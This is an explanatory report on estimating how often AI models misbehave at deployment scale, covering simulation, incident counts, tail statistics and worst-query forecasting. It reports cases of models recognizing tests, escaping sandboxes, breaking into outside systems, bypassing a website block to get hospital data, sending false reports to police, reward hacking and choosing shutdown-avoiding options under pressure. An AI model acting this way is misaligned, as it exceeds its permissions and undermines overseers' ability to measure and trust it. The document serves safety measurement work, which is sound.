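OpenAI does not expect its method to measure misbehavior rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a misbehavior would happen 5,000 times in a billion messages, or 15,000 times in a day with 3 billion messages. A sample of 700,000 messages would contain about three or four cases, too few to estimate the rate reliably.

The limit is higher for a misbehavior that nobody has thought to look for, because an auditor has to notice a pattern among unlabeled replies. Williams and colleagues assume that their automated audit would notice any new type that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, they could rule out only new types that occurred in GPT-5.4's traffic more often than about once in 35,000 turns, or 28,600 per billion. There is little evidence for the assumption so far, because the audit's one success, calculator hacking,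 was fairly common when it appeared.

When a misbehavior's rate is below these limits, finding no cases is weak evidence that it never happens. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, the researchers note, a simulation of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of containing it. They recommend tests that deliberately look for such failures, with a statistical correction for the skewed sample.

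Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because an agent's next step depends on files, websites and other programs that may have changed since the original session. Running an unreleased model on the real ones could cause the damage that the simulation is supposed to predict. The group tried having a second model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.4 then compared real and simulated sessions side by side. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. After the group gave the second model the original session, the code and records of past tool calls, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A newer model than GPT-5.4 might still notice differences.

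Outside researchers can't run the full method because they have no access to private conversations. They can partly substitute WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to catch a large misstatement by a developer, at least for chatbots.

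### Models that recognize tests

A misbehavior rate measured in a test may not apply to real use if the model can distinguish the two. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behavior and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" made many of the tests easy to identify. Most of the real conversations it misclassified seem to have come from students with homework or users trying out the model's abilities.

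GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment in 26.8% of cases in tests for scheming (secretly working against the developer), 1.2% in tests for reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating), and 0.018% in real traffic. These rates count unprompted mentions, which are different from recognizing a test when asked.

Tests could either understate or overstate how often models misbehave in real use. Models may behave better when they know they are being tested, which would make the measured rate too low. However, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about who is grading them and what the grader wants, and these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests are useful for ranking models, but nobody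 can convert a test result into a real-use rate with a standard correction.

Simulation may also lose some of its advantage. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in simulated tools can reveal that a task is artificial, and that newer models are better at spotting them. The 5.12% figure is for GPT-5.2, which is several models old. According to the official safety report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the more recent GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

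### Percentages from tests

Developers publish many more misbehavior rates from tests than from real use, mostly in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports a typical example from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In two tests without safeguards, the model tried to escape or tamper with its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, in 1.5% of runs.

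The 1.5% rate has a proper denominator, but it comes from very unusual tasks, which Anthropic designed so that the model could not solve them without escaping. It would be meaningless to multiply that rate by a billion ordinary interactions and predict 15 million escape attempts. Comparing models on the same kind of test makes more sense. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 tried to get around boundaries about 85% less often than two of its earlier models.

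A second figure comes from a review of old test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models reached the internet during security tests and broke into the systems of three organizations. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude had internet access in 141,006 test runs. If each incident was a single run, the rate is one in 47,000 runs. With only three cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be between a fifth of that and three times as high.

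Applying this rate to customers' use of Claude would be a mistake for a different reason. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a setup error had given them access. Anthropic blames the setup more than the models. Customers don't usually ask Claude to break into a system they wrongly describe as a simulation, so the rate in real use could be much lower.

Anthropic later widened its search and found more cases, which *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups into four kinds, including getting around access restrictions and submitting forms on real websites. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a sighting in an unsolved murder and sent it to the police, whose website treated it as spam. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the break-ins.

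ITmedia adds that the company runs each test task hundreds or thousands of times, which brings out rare behavior. Those repeats measure how likely a single task is to elicit that behavior, not how often it occurs in real use.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

In late September 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, a count that came from unnamed sources. In each, a model had done something that an outside evaluator would consider a problem, such as escaping a sandbox or trying to avoid monitoring. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm.

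The report gives no way to calculate a misbehavior rate, so its incident total doesn't show that the rate is high. The incidents come from both internal tests and real use, and in some of the tests the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. The total also combines successful attempts to get past safeguards with failed ones.

The only hint of the total number of runs is that Anthropic and other companies carry out "hundreds of thousands of test runs", or more. Mills notes that a small percentage of these could produce tens of thousands of incidents. The figures are only roughly consistent. At the 1.5% rate from the Opus 5.5 tests, 20,000 incidents would take about 1.3 million runs. With 500,000 runs, the rate would have to be 4%. These calculations cover only tests, because the report gives no volume for real use. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands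 Of AI Incidents* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of "petabytes of agent activity logs", but the size of a log doesn't show how many runs it records.

Combining adversarial tests with real use can overstate the rate of misbehavior in real use, even when every number is known. In a hypothetical example, a developer runs a million adversarial tests, and the model misbehaves in 1.5% of them, or 15,000 times. The same model takes a billion steps in real use and misbehaves in one in a million, or 1,000 times. Dividing all 16,000 incidents by the total number of tests and steps gives a rate of about 16 in a million, which is about 16 times the rate in real use.

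If the developer then doubles its testing, the total rises to 31,000, although the model is no more dangerous. If it stops testing, the total falls by 94%. Ranking companies by their incident counts would therefore reward those that tested least.

It is also unclear what counts as one incident. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. That could be one incident or several hundred, depending on whether you count attacks or agents.

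### Later disclosures

Since then, the public record has grown mainly through lists of individual cases. OpenAI first disclosed six, along with a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In mid-October it added four more, two of which it rated as critical. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose those two until months after they happened. By then OpenAI's list had 19 entries, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*.

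Incident totals range from 19 to tens of thousands, depending on who is counting and what they include. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, cites 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems, had collected 59 publicly reported incidents by the end of October, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. None of these totals comes with the number of interactions that produced it.

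Reporting delays also distort the lists. In Manifold's collection, half of the disclosures came more than 70 days after the incident began. A list of September's incidents compiled in early October would probably miss most of them, so September would look safer than June even if nothing had changed. IT Brew also reports that only 12% of the disclosures identified the exact model and version, so most cases can't be included in a rate for any particular model.

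Measured rates also leave out misbehaviors that nobody notices. If p is the true rate and d is the probability that a misbehavior is detected once it occurs, n interactions will yield about n × p × d recorded cases. A monitor that catches one in five misbehaviors therefore gives a measured rate that is one fifth of the true rate. In one of OpenAI's two critical cases, a model kept looking for a way around a government website's block until it could download hospital data. According to Financiarul, the AI model grading the task marked some of the answers right and others wrong but did not consistently flag the unauthorized access.

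Companies have the data needed to calculate a real-use rate. If reviewers confirmed ten serious misbehaviors among the roughly one billion agent decisions that Anthropic's monitoring system analyzed in August 2026, the recorded rate would be about one in 100 million decisions. Anthropic could correct for missed cases by planting known misbehaviors in the logs and counting how many the monitor caught. Outsiders may soon be able to check such figures at OpenAI, which has agreed to give four independent evaluators access to its internal systems. Apollo Research, one of the four, will see records of flagged behavior, according to ITPro.

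## When the worst case matters more than the average

A misbehavior rate is an average, and people can plan around an average as long as no single event matters much. Sabhapandit (2019), in *Extremes and Records*, gives the example of a drive to the airport. Most visitors to a research institute can rely on the average of past journey times, but if the director has to catch a particular flight to secure the institute's funding, the longest past journey is a better guide.

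Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions will probably see only its typical behavior, but a company that runs it for a billion interactions will see nearly every behavior that occurs once in a hundred million. The company still cares about the system's propensity, meaning how strongly it tends to behave a certain way in given circumstances. At that scale, though, the propensity shows up in the worst interaction as well as in the average one.

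### The largest of n draws

If each of n interactions is scored 1 when it contains the misbehavior and 0 when it doesn't, the average score is the observed rate, and the maximum is 1 if the misbehavior occurred at least once. The aggregate risk, 1 − (1 − p)^n, is the probability that the maximum is 1. At a rate of one in a million, the maximum of a thousand interactions is almost always 0 and the maximum of a billion is practically always 1, although the expected average is one in a million in both cases.

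The harm from one misbehavior can be tiny or enormous. Suppose the harms of n misbehaviors are independent draws from the same distribution, and let S(x) be the probability that one draw exceeds x. The probability that all n draws stay at or below x is (1 − S(x))^n, or about e^(−nS(x)) when S(x) is small. The worst draw is almost certainly below x if nS(x) is far below 1, and almost certainly above x if nS(x) is far above 1. It therefore usually lies near the level where S(x) = 1/n, which marks the top 1/n of the distribution.

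*Empirical distribution of k-word matches in biological sequences* (2008) calls this level the "characteristic largest value", which on average one of the n draws reaches. The worst draw reaches it 63% of the time, because an expected count of 1 gives an aggregate risk of 63%.

Each misbehavior is one draw from the distribution of severity, so there are far fewer draws than interactions. At a rate of one misbehavior per million interactions, a billion interactions produce about 1,000 misbehaviors, and the worst of them lies near the 99.9th percentile of severity.

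### How the worst event grows with scale

The tail of the distribution, its rare and extreme end, determines how much worse the worst event gets as n grows. The table gives the top 1/n level for three standard shapes.

| Tail | Unit | n = 1,000 | n = 1 million | n = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Standard deviations above the mean | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Exponential | Multiples of the mean | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
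| Pareto, exponent 2 | Multiples of the minimum | 32 | 1,000 | about 32,000 |

The last two rows come from setting S(x) equal to 1/n and solving for x. For an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, S(x) = e^(−x), so the level is ln n, and every thousandfold increase in n adds 6.9. For a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and exponent α, S(x) = x^(−α), so the level is n^(1/α), which is the square root of n when α = 2. The normal distribution has no such exact formula, but Sabhapandit shows that its level grows roughly as √(2 ln n), more slowly than either of the others.

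A millionfold increase in the number of events therefore roughly doubles the worst one under a normal tail, triples it under an exponential tail and multiplies it by 1,000 under this Pareto tail. With a normal tail, some events are so extreme that no realistic deployment would produce them. Bouchaud and Potters, in *Theory of Financial Risk*, put the probability of a ten-standard-deviation event below 2 × 10^−23 and write that "it never happens". The chance of seeing one in a trillion draws would be about 2 in 100 billion.

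The worst event also becomes harder to predict as the tail gets heavier. Over a billion draws, the middle 90% of outcomes for the maximum runs from 5.8 to 6.5 standard deviations under the normal tail, from about 20 to 24 means under the exponential tail, and from about 18,000 to 140,000 times the minimum under the Pareto tail.

Some harms have a ceiling. If a customer-service agent can refund at most $500 at a time, more traffic will eventually produce a wrongful refund of about $500, but never a larger one. Developers can create such ceilings by limiting what an agent can spend, delete or send. Elicitation probabilities have a ceiling of 1. Jones and colleagues apply the same 1/n rule to them to estimate the worst-query risk, which is the largest elicitation probability among a deployment's queries. Under this rule, the 99th percentile is a rough estimate of the largest probability among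 100 queries, and the 99.99th percentile is the estimate for 10,000.

Nobody knows how heavy-tailed the harms of AI misbehavior are, and the answer probably varies by type of harm. Insurers already model different risks with different tails. According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), actuaries use a Pareto distribution for fire claims but a lognormal one for motor claims, whose largest values eventually grow more slowly as claims accumulate.

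Cyberattacks and software failures that hit many organizations at once may be the closest analogue to AI accidents that has a usable record. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, collected more than 150 such events from insurance claims of 2020 to 2024 and used the number of victims as a proxy for the loss. An event ten times as large was about 5.5 times as rare, which corresponds to a Pareto exponent of 0.74. At that exponent, the largest event would grow faster than the number of events, becoming about 11,000 times as large with a thousand times as many events. An exact Pareto tail with an exponent of 1 or less also has no finite average, although real losses have a limit because the number of companies is finite.

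Those figures are uncertain, because two distributions with thinner tails fit the data about as well, and fitting a tail to so few events leaves a lot of room for error. Henderson and colleagues expect an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data about once in 206 years, but the standard deviation across their repeated fits is 621 years. They also suspect that a pure Pareto tail is too pessimistic, because people react while an event is under way. During the 2017 NotPetya attack, for example, companies not yet hit switched off their computers as the news spread.

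Rare failures from a heavy-tailed distribution can also go unnoticed among light-tailed ones. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes to model the losses of an AI system with the known distribution for a similar system without AI, plus a small probability of a failure from a heavy-tailed distribution. For example, suppose that 9,999 failures in 10,000 follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the remaining one follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and exponent 2. The worst of 1,000 failures would be around 6.9, the same as in the exponential row of the table. The worst of a million would be around 14.5, close enough to the exponential value of 13.8 that a developer who had recorded them all would have little reason to doubt the exponential tail. But the worst of a billion would be around 316, instead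 of 20.7.

Public records suggest that the worst AI incidents are becoming more costly. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that reported incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, while the largest losses rose. The notable case in 2022 was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. In 2025, a solar company sued Google, alleging that false claims in Google's AI search feature had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues read this as a sign of thickening tails, meaning that extreme losses are becoming more likely.

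Part of the rise would have happened even if the tail had not changed. Usage grew so fast that the number of incidents roughly quadrupled in those two years, and taking four times as many draws from the Pareto distribution in the table would double the largest draw. The jump from a disputed refund to tens of millions is far bigger, which suggests that people had also begun to use AI where mistakes cost more. But these are a few selected cases, and according to the report, its incident data are too noisy for strong conclusions.

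### Events that happen and events that a search can find

The maximum over n interactions is the worst event that occurs, which can be far less severe than the worst event someone could cause by searching for it. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical AI engineering assistant whose action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal quantities are all too large at once. If each is too large on one input in 100, and they vary independently, a random input is catastrophic with probability (1/100)^20, or 10^−40. In a deployment with a trillion interactions a year, such an input would occur on average about once every 10^28 years. A researcher who could inspect the model might still construct one on purpose.

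A search can therefore find a behavior that, as Jones and colleagues put it, is "too rare to ever come up in practice". It can also miss behavior that does come up, because it covered the wrong kind of input or stopped at an input that was only better than similar ones. So the result of a search doesn't show whether users will see the misbehavior.

The gap between the worst case that testers can find and the worst event in ordinary traffic narrows when users also search for failures. Suppose a particular sentence gets past a model's refusals half the time, but ordinary users would type it only once in 10^20 messages. It poses practically no risk until somebody finds it and posts it online, after which thousands of people may send it in a day. The Alignment Research Center warns that users may search with more resources than the developer's own testers had. The worst case that a determined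 search can find is therefore often the more realistic figure for misuse, while the worst event in ordinary traffic is a better guide to accidents among people who mean no harm.

Even a very small search can find a far riskier version of a request. Angell and colleagues tested rewordings that used only ordinary language, so real users could easily stumble on such a version.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) tries to combine the two approaches. Its method searches for increasingly severe behavior and tracks how probable each prompt is under a stated distribution. This produces a severe example and an estimate of how rarely it would arise. All ten openly available models tested had a tail of rare, severe behavior, and each further step of the search revealed more severe cases. The paper defines a tail jointly by the model, the measure of severity and the distribution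 of prompts, so a model has no single worst case that holds for every group of users.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Capability claims also concern a kind of maximum, the best performance that anyone could get from the model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites an account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". To find out whether a model can write a working cyberattack, testers therefore give it good tools, careful instructions and several attempts, because a failure may only mean that they asked badly.

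Claims about propensity describe what a system does under the conditions it actually meets. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that researchers still mostly measure propensities as aggregates. An aggregate can conceal large differences between circumstances. Sehwag and Siegel (2025), in *Crumbling Under Pressure*, describe a benchmark that gives an agent a safe method that keeps failing and a harmful shortcut that works. Without added pressure, models chose the shortcut in 18.6% of cases on average. Under pressure, such as urgent deadlines or threats to replace the agent, they chose it in 46.9%. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest rate without pressure, 2.2%, but this rose to 40.3% under maximum pressure when the harmful tool also had an innocent-sounding name.

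These percentages come from artificial dilemmas and from models that companies have since replaced, so they don't measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use. But they show why a large deployment tests a model more severely than a small trial under calm conditions. If one conversation in 100,000 put an agent under pressure like o3's worst case, a test of 3,000 conversations would probably include none. A billion conversations would include 10,000, and at o3's worst-case rate about 4,000 of them would end in misbehavior.

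Finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability is also less reassuring at scale. A model that writes a working attack once in a million attempts lacks the capability under the definition above, because it doesn't succeed reliably. Yet a billion attempts would still produce about 1,000 working attacks. These matter only if someone can tell them from the failures. A person reading answers one by one would probably give up before finding one, but a program that tests each attempt automatically could keep going.

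### Harms that add up and harms that cannot be undone

Whether to judge a release by the average or the worst case depends on the kind of harm. Suppose each of a chatbot's answers is worth one cent to its users, and one answer in a million is a misbehavior that costs them $100. The expected cost is a hundredth of a cent per answer. After a billion answers, users have on average gained $10 million and lost $100,000. After a thousand answers, both amounts are a million times smaller, but their ratio is the same. Misbehavior is nearly certain at the larger scale, but this is no new reason against the release, because the benefits grow along with the harms.

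This reasoning fails if nothing can make up for the harm. A developer might then require the chance of even one such event over the whole deployment to stay below 1%. For small probabilities, that means np must be below 0.01, so the rate must be below one in 100 billion for a billion interactions and one in 100 trillion for a trillion. The permitted rate is inversely proportional to the size of the deployment, so a model that is safe enough for a small service may not be safe enough for a large one.

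*RADE* (2026), a proposal for deciding how to deploy language models, uses both average-case and worst-case reasoning. It subtracts the expected loss from failures from the value a system delivers when the two can be measured on the same scale. For harms that can't be measured this way, it sets separate limits that apply no matter how much value the system delivers.

Economists might weigh a catastrophe by its expected cost, which may be defensible if society can recover from the loss. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and its probability per answer were 10^−15. The expected cost would be a tenth of a cent per answer, less than the cent that the answer is worth. By this reasoning, the release is justified at any scale. Even at 10^15 answers, when a catastrophe is more likely than not, users would have gained $10 trillion. But if the catastrophe would end the deployment and everything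 that depends on it, no later benefits could make up for it. The benefits continue only until a catastrophe happens, and the chance of avoiding one through n interactions is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks with every interaction.

The two kinds of harm are also harder to separate when the tail is heavy. Financial losses add up, but a few events may account for most of the total. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) studied thefts and failures in blockchain-based financial systems where an emergency intervention could have limited the damage. Fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80% of the losses. The paper concludes that the losses follow a power law, although the very low p-value it reports would normally count against such a fit. The losses are concentrated in those few incidents whether or not a power law fits. A test that missed them would have seriously underestimated the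 average loss.

Insurers face the same difficulty. They normally reduce their risk by selling many policies, whose good and bad years partly cancel out. Trout and colleagues warn that this stops working when the tail is heavy enough, because each new policy then adds more exposure to catastrophe than its premium covers.

### Correcting errors before they accumulate

In *low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. Then only the system's average behavior over long periods matters, where "long" means much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. When users or conditions change, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining on the new cases corrects it before the damage becomes serious.

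In his formal version, T is the number of decisions, ρ is the largest difference that one decision can make to the total value, and k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. The goal is for the system to fall short of a perfectly aligned one by no more than a constant times ρk√T. If T grows a hundredfold, this limit grows only tenfold, so the permitted loss per decision falls to a tenth, and it approaches zero as T keeps growing.

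The result depends heavily on k, the number of decisions made before a correction arrives. This number grows with traffic even if retraining takes the same number of days. At 3 billion messages a day and a two-week delay, k is 42 billion, and a misbehavior with a rate of one in a million happens 42,000 times before the correction. That may be acceptable for rude replies. The delay also includes the time before anyone notices the misbehavior. If each instance has a one in five chance of being detected, an average of five occur by the time somebody detects the first. Some of OpenAI's recent incidents went undiscovered for months.

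The mathematical guarantee for retraining applies only to models simpler than neural networks, and it assumes that the training signal correctly measures how good each decision was. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks in practice, but he doesn't claim that retraining is sure to work. A later comment under his post goes further, calling the low-stakes problem essentially solved. The evidence from ChatGPT is more mixed. Calculator hacking, for example, was about three times as common in GPT-5.4 as in the model before it.

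Many low-stakes decisions can together lead to a bad outcome. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still make that world much worse if people couldn't understand the steps' combined effect. No single event would stand out as the worst, and the average would look fine if people measured the wrong thing.

OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman makes a practical case for correction in a passage that Willison (2023) reproduces. He argues that early and frequent contact with reality reveals errors that developers failed to predict, and he suggests releasing a series of slightly better versions instead of occasional large jumps. This works well for failures that appear in a mild form first, because the mild cases serve as a warning of the serious ones.

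The main reply is that some incidents do irreversible harm the first time they happen. A developer can retrain a model that has published instructions for a weapon, but cannot retrieve the instructions. The low-stakes assumption explicitly excludes such cases, along with AI systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources from people. Christiano presents low stakes as one half of the alignment problem and catastrophes as the other, and does not claim the real world is low-stakes.

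A first event may also damage the process for correcting errors. Anthropic warns that misaligned models used for alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, could sabotage that research in ways that "we fail to notice or unwind". Unnoticed errors never become training data, so the low-stakes account, in which every error eventually does, doesn't cover them. An error in the research itself could also carry over into the next model.

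### From misbehavior to harm

Most misbehavior causes little or no harm, so near-certain misbehavior does not make catastrophe near-certain. The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* uses three definitions. The strictest includes only harmful answers, a wider one adds answers that failed to refuse, and the widest adds gibberish. GPT-OSS, one of the models tested, produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers to the test prompts. At that rate, a billion answers would include 61 million that count as failures under the widest definition, even if none of them hurt anyone.

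Misbehavior that could do harm usually has to get past other barriers. A filter may block the answer, a person may refuse to approve an agent's action, or a bank may stop a suspicious payment. Let s be the probability that a misbehavior defeats every safeguard and causes a catastrophe. If misbehaviors occur independently and each has the same chance of getting through, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

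1 − (1 − ps)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−nps)

If one in a million interactions leads to misbehavior, and the chance s that a misbehavior is catastrophic is also one in a million, then the expected totals over a billion interactions are 1,000 misbehaviors and 0.001 catastrophes. At least one misbehavior is practically certain, but the chance of a catastrophe is about 0.1%.

s could be as low as one in a million if three safeguards each fail once in 100 times and their failures are independent. If the safeguards share a weakness, the true value could be much higher.

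The value of s is also an average over very different misbehaviors. It would be one in a million if 9,999 misbehaviors in 10,000 had no chance of causing a catastrophe and the remaining one had a 1% chance. A company that tested its safeguards on 1,000 typical misbehaviors would probably miss the dangerous type and conclude that the safeguards always work. Both p and s can therefore depend on cases too rare to appear in ordinary tests.

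The 0.1% chance also covers only a billion interactions. At 3 billion messages a day, ChatGPT handles about 1.1 trillion a year. If the same two probabilities applied to that traffic, the expected number of catastrophes would be about 1.1 a year, and the chance of at least one in a year would be about two in three.

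## Estimating rates too low to show up in tests

A developer who runs 100,000 test interactions and sees no misbehavior can rule out high misbehavior rates, but can't tell a rate of one in a million from zero. Running more tests rules out lower rates too, but slowly and at great expense. Several research groups have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each test than whether the model misbehaved.

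### What a clean record rules out

Let N be the number of tests, all drawn independently from the population of interactions that the model will meet in use. If the misbehavior rate is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^N. Statisticians conventionally reject any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

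Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small rates ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/N

The rule of three states that if a misbehavior never appears in n independent tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is about 3/n. After 100,000 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as three in 100,000, and at that rate a billion interactions would contain about 30,000 misbehaviors.

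| Clean tests (N) | Highest rate not ruled out | Expected count in a billion interactions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

For 99% confidence, the upper limit is 4.6/N instead of 3/N. If the test contains one misbehavior instead of none, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/N. The same arithmetic applies to deployment simulation, which can't reliably measure the rates of events too rare for its sample size, however realistic its conversations are.

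The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, so the limit is not an estimate of it. Nor is "95% confidence" the probability that this particular model's rate is below the limit, which also depends on what the developer believed before the test. Suppose that every rate between 0 and 1 seemed equally plausible beforehand. After N clean tests, the chance that the next n interactions are all clean would then be (N + 1)/(N + n + 1). With 100,000 clean tests, that is about 50% for another 100,000 interactions and one in 10,000 for a billion. A developer with good reason to expect a very low rate would calculate a higher chance, but mostly because of that prior expectation rather than the test.

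Proving a whole deployment safe this way takes about 58 clean tests for every interaction in the deployment. For the aggregate risk to stay below 5%, the expected count np must stay below about 0.051, and dividing 3 by 0.051 gives about 58.

The rule assumes the grader notices every misbehavior. If it catches each one with probability d, the limit becomes 3/(N × d). After 100,000 clean tests with a grader that catches one case in five, the limit would allow 150,000 misbehaviors in a billion interactions. The test results also apply to only one version of the model. A developer who retrains the model has to start counting again, unless there is some reason to think the change couldn't have raised the rate.

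### An old problem in critical software

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem decades ago. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini observed that the required reliability was often near or beyond the limits of the state of the art, and that developers of the most critical software did not usually demonstrate rigorously that they had achieved it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini recalled that they wrote the 1993 paper because some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below 10^−9 per hour.

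By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per billion hours takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 340 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center concluded that statistical methods cannot quantify reliability at such levels. They considered two ways around the problem. Reliability growth models project a future failure rate from how failures become rarer as engineers fix faults, but they still required too much testing. Fault-tolerant software runs several separately programmed versions, so that one can fail without bringing down the system. If two versions each failed independently in one hour out of 100,000, both would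 fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Engineers could then test each version for about 300,000 hours instead of testing the pair for billions. Butler and Finelli identified independence as the key assumption and concluded that fault tolerance did not make the reliability measurable. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

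A chatbot can be tested faster than a flight computer, because its developer can run thousands of copies at once and each test takes seconds. If running and grading a test costs a tenth of a cent, 3 billion tests would cost $3 million, which a large company could afford. The same number of agent tasks at a dollar each would cost $3 billion. If a harm must occur in fewer than one in 100 billion interactions, the developer would need 300 billion tests without a failure, which would cost $300 million even at a tenth of a cent each.

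### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A pass-or-fail test treats all refusals alike. Yet one refused query may have an elicitation probability of one in 1,000, while another has one in a trillion. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues uses this difference. It measures how close each test query came to eliciting the misbehavior, then projects how much closer the worst query would come in a larger set. The method has six steps:

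1. Draw a test set, typically 100 to 1,000 queries, from the population that the model will face.
2. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query.
3. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p).
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share of test queries that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, this is 0.1% for the highest score and 1% for the tenth.
5. Plot the logarithm of that share against the score and fit a straight line through the ten points.
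6. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries in the deployment, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The result is a forecast of the worst-query risk.

The score takes two logarithms because a probability cannot exceed 1. The inner part, −ln p, is 0 when a query is certain to produce misbehavior and grows as misbehavior becomes less likely, reaching 9.2 for a probability of one in 10,000 and 13.8 for one in a million. The outer part turns this into a number that rises with the risk and has no upper or lower limit, so the line can be extended any distance and still convert back into a probability between 0 and 1.

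The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximum values. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. This means they assume that the score has an exponential tail, which is a much weaker assumption than that the harm has one.

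Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability p is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000. From the first to the second, the share of queries with at least that probability falls tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, and −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If this trend continues as a straight line on log-log axes, every further tenfold increase in queries reduces −ln p by another third.

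| Queries | −ln p of the worst query | Score | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |

The first two rows come from the test and the others are forecasts. An ordinary test, with one answer to each of the 1,000 queries, would almost certainly have found no misbehavior. The forecast for a deployment of 100,000 queries is that it will include a query that elicits the misbehavior in about one of every 60 answers to it.

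The fitted line also gives the behavior frequency, the share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues estimate the aggregate risk by simulating a deployment. They assign each simulated query an elicitation probability, using measured values for ordinary queries and the extended line for queries too rare to appear in the test. Then they use the usual formula to calculate the probability of at least one misbehavior.

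### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the method, the group needed sets of queries large enough to compare its forecasts with actual results. For each of ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, it had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 queries meant to extract instructions. It then used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast what would happen in sets of 10,000 or more. In a second experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different standing instructions, and the misbehavior was choosing the option that gained power, avoided a shutdown or copied the model elsewhere.

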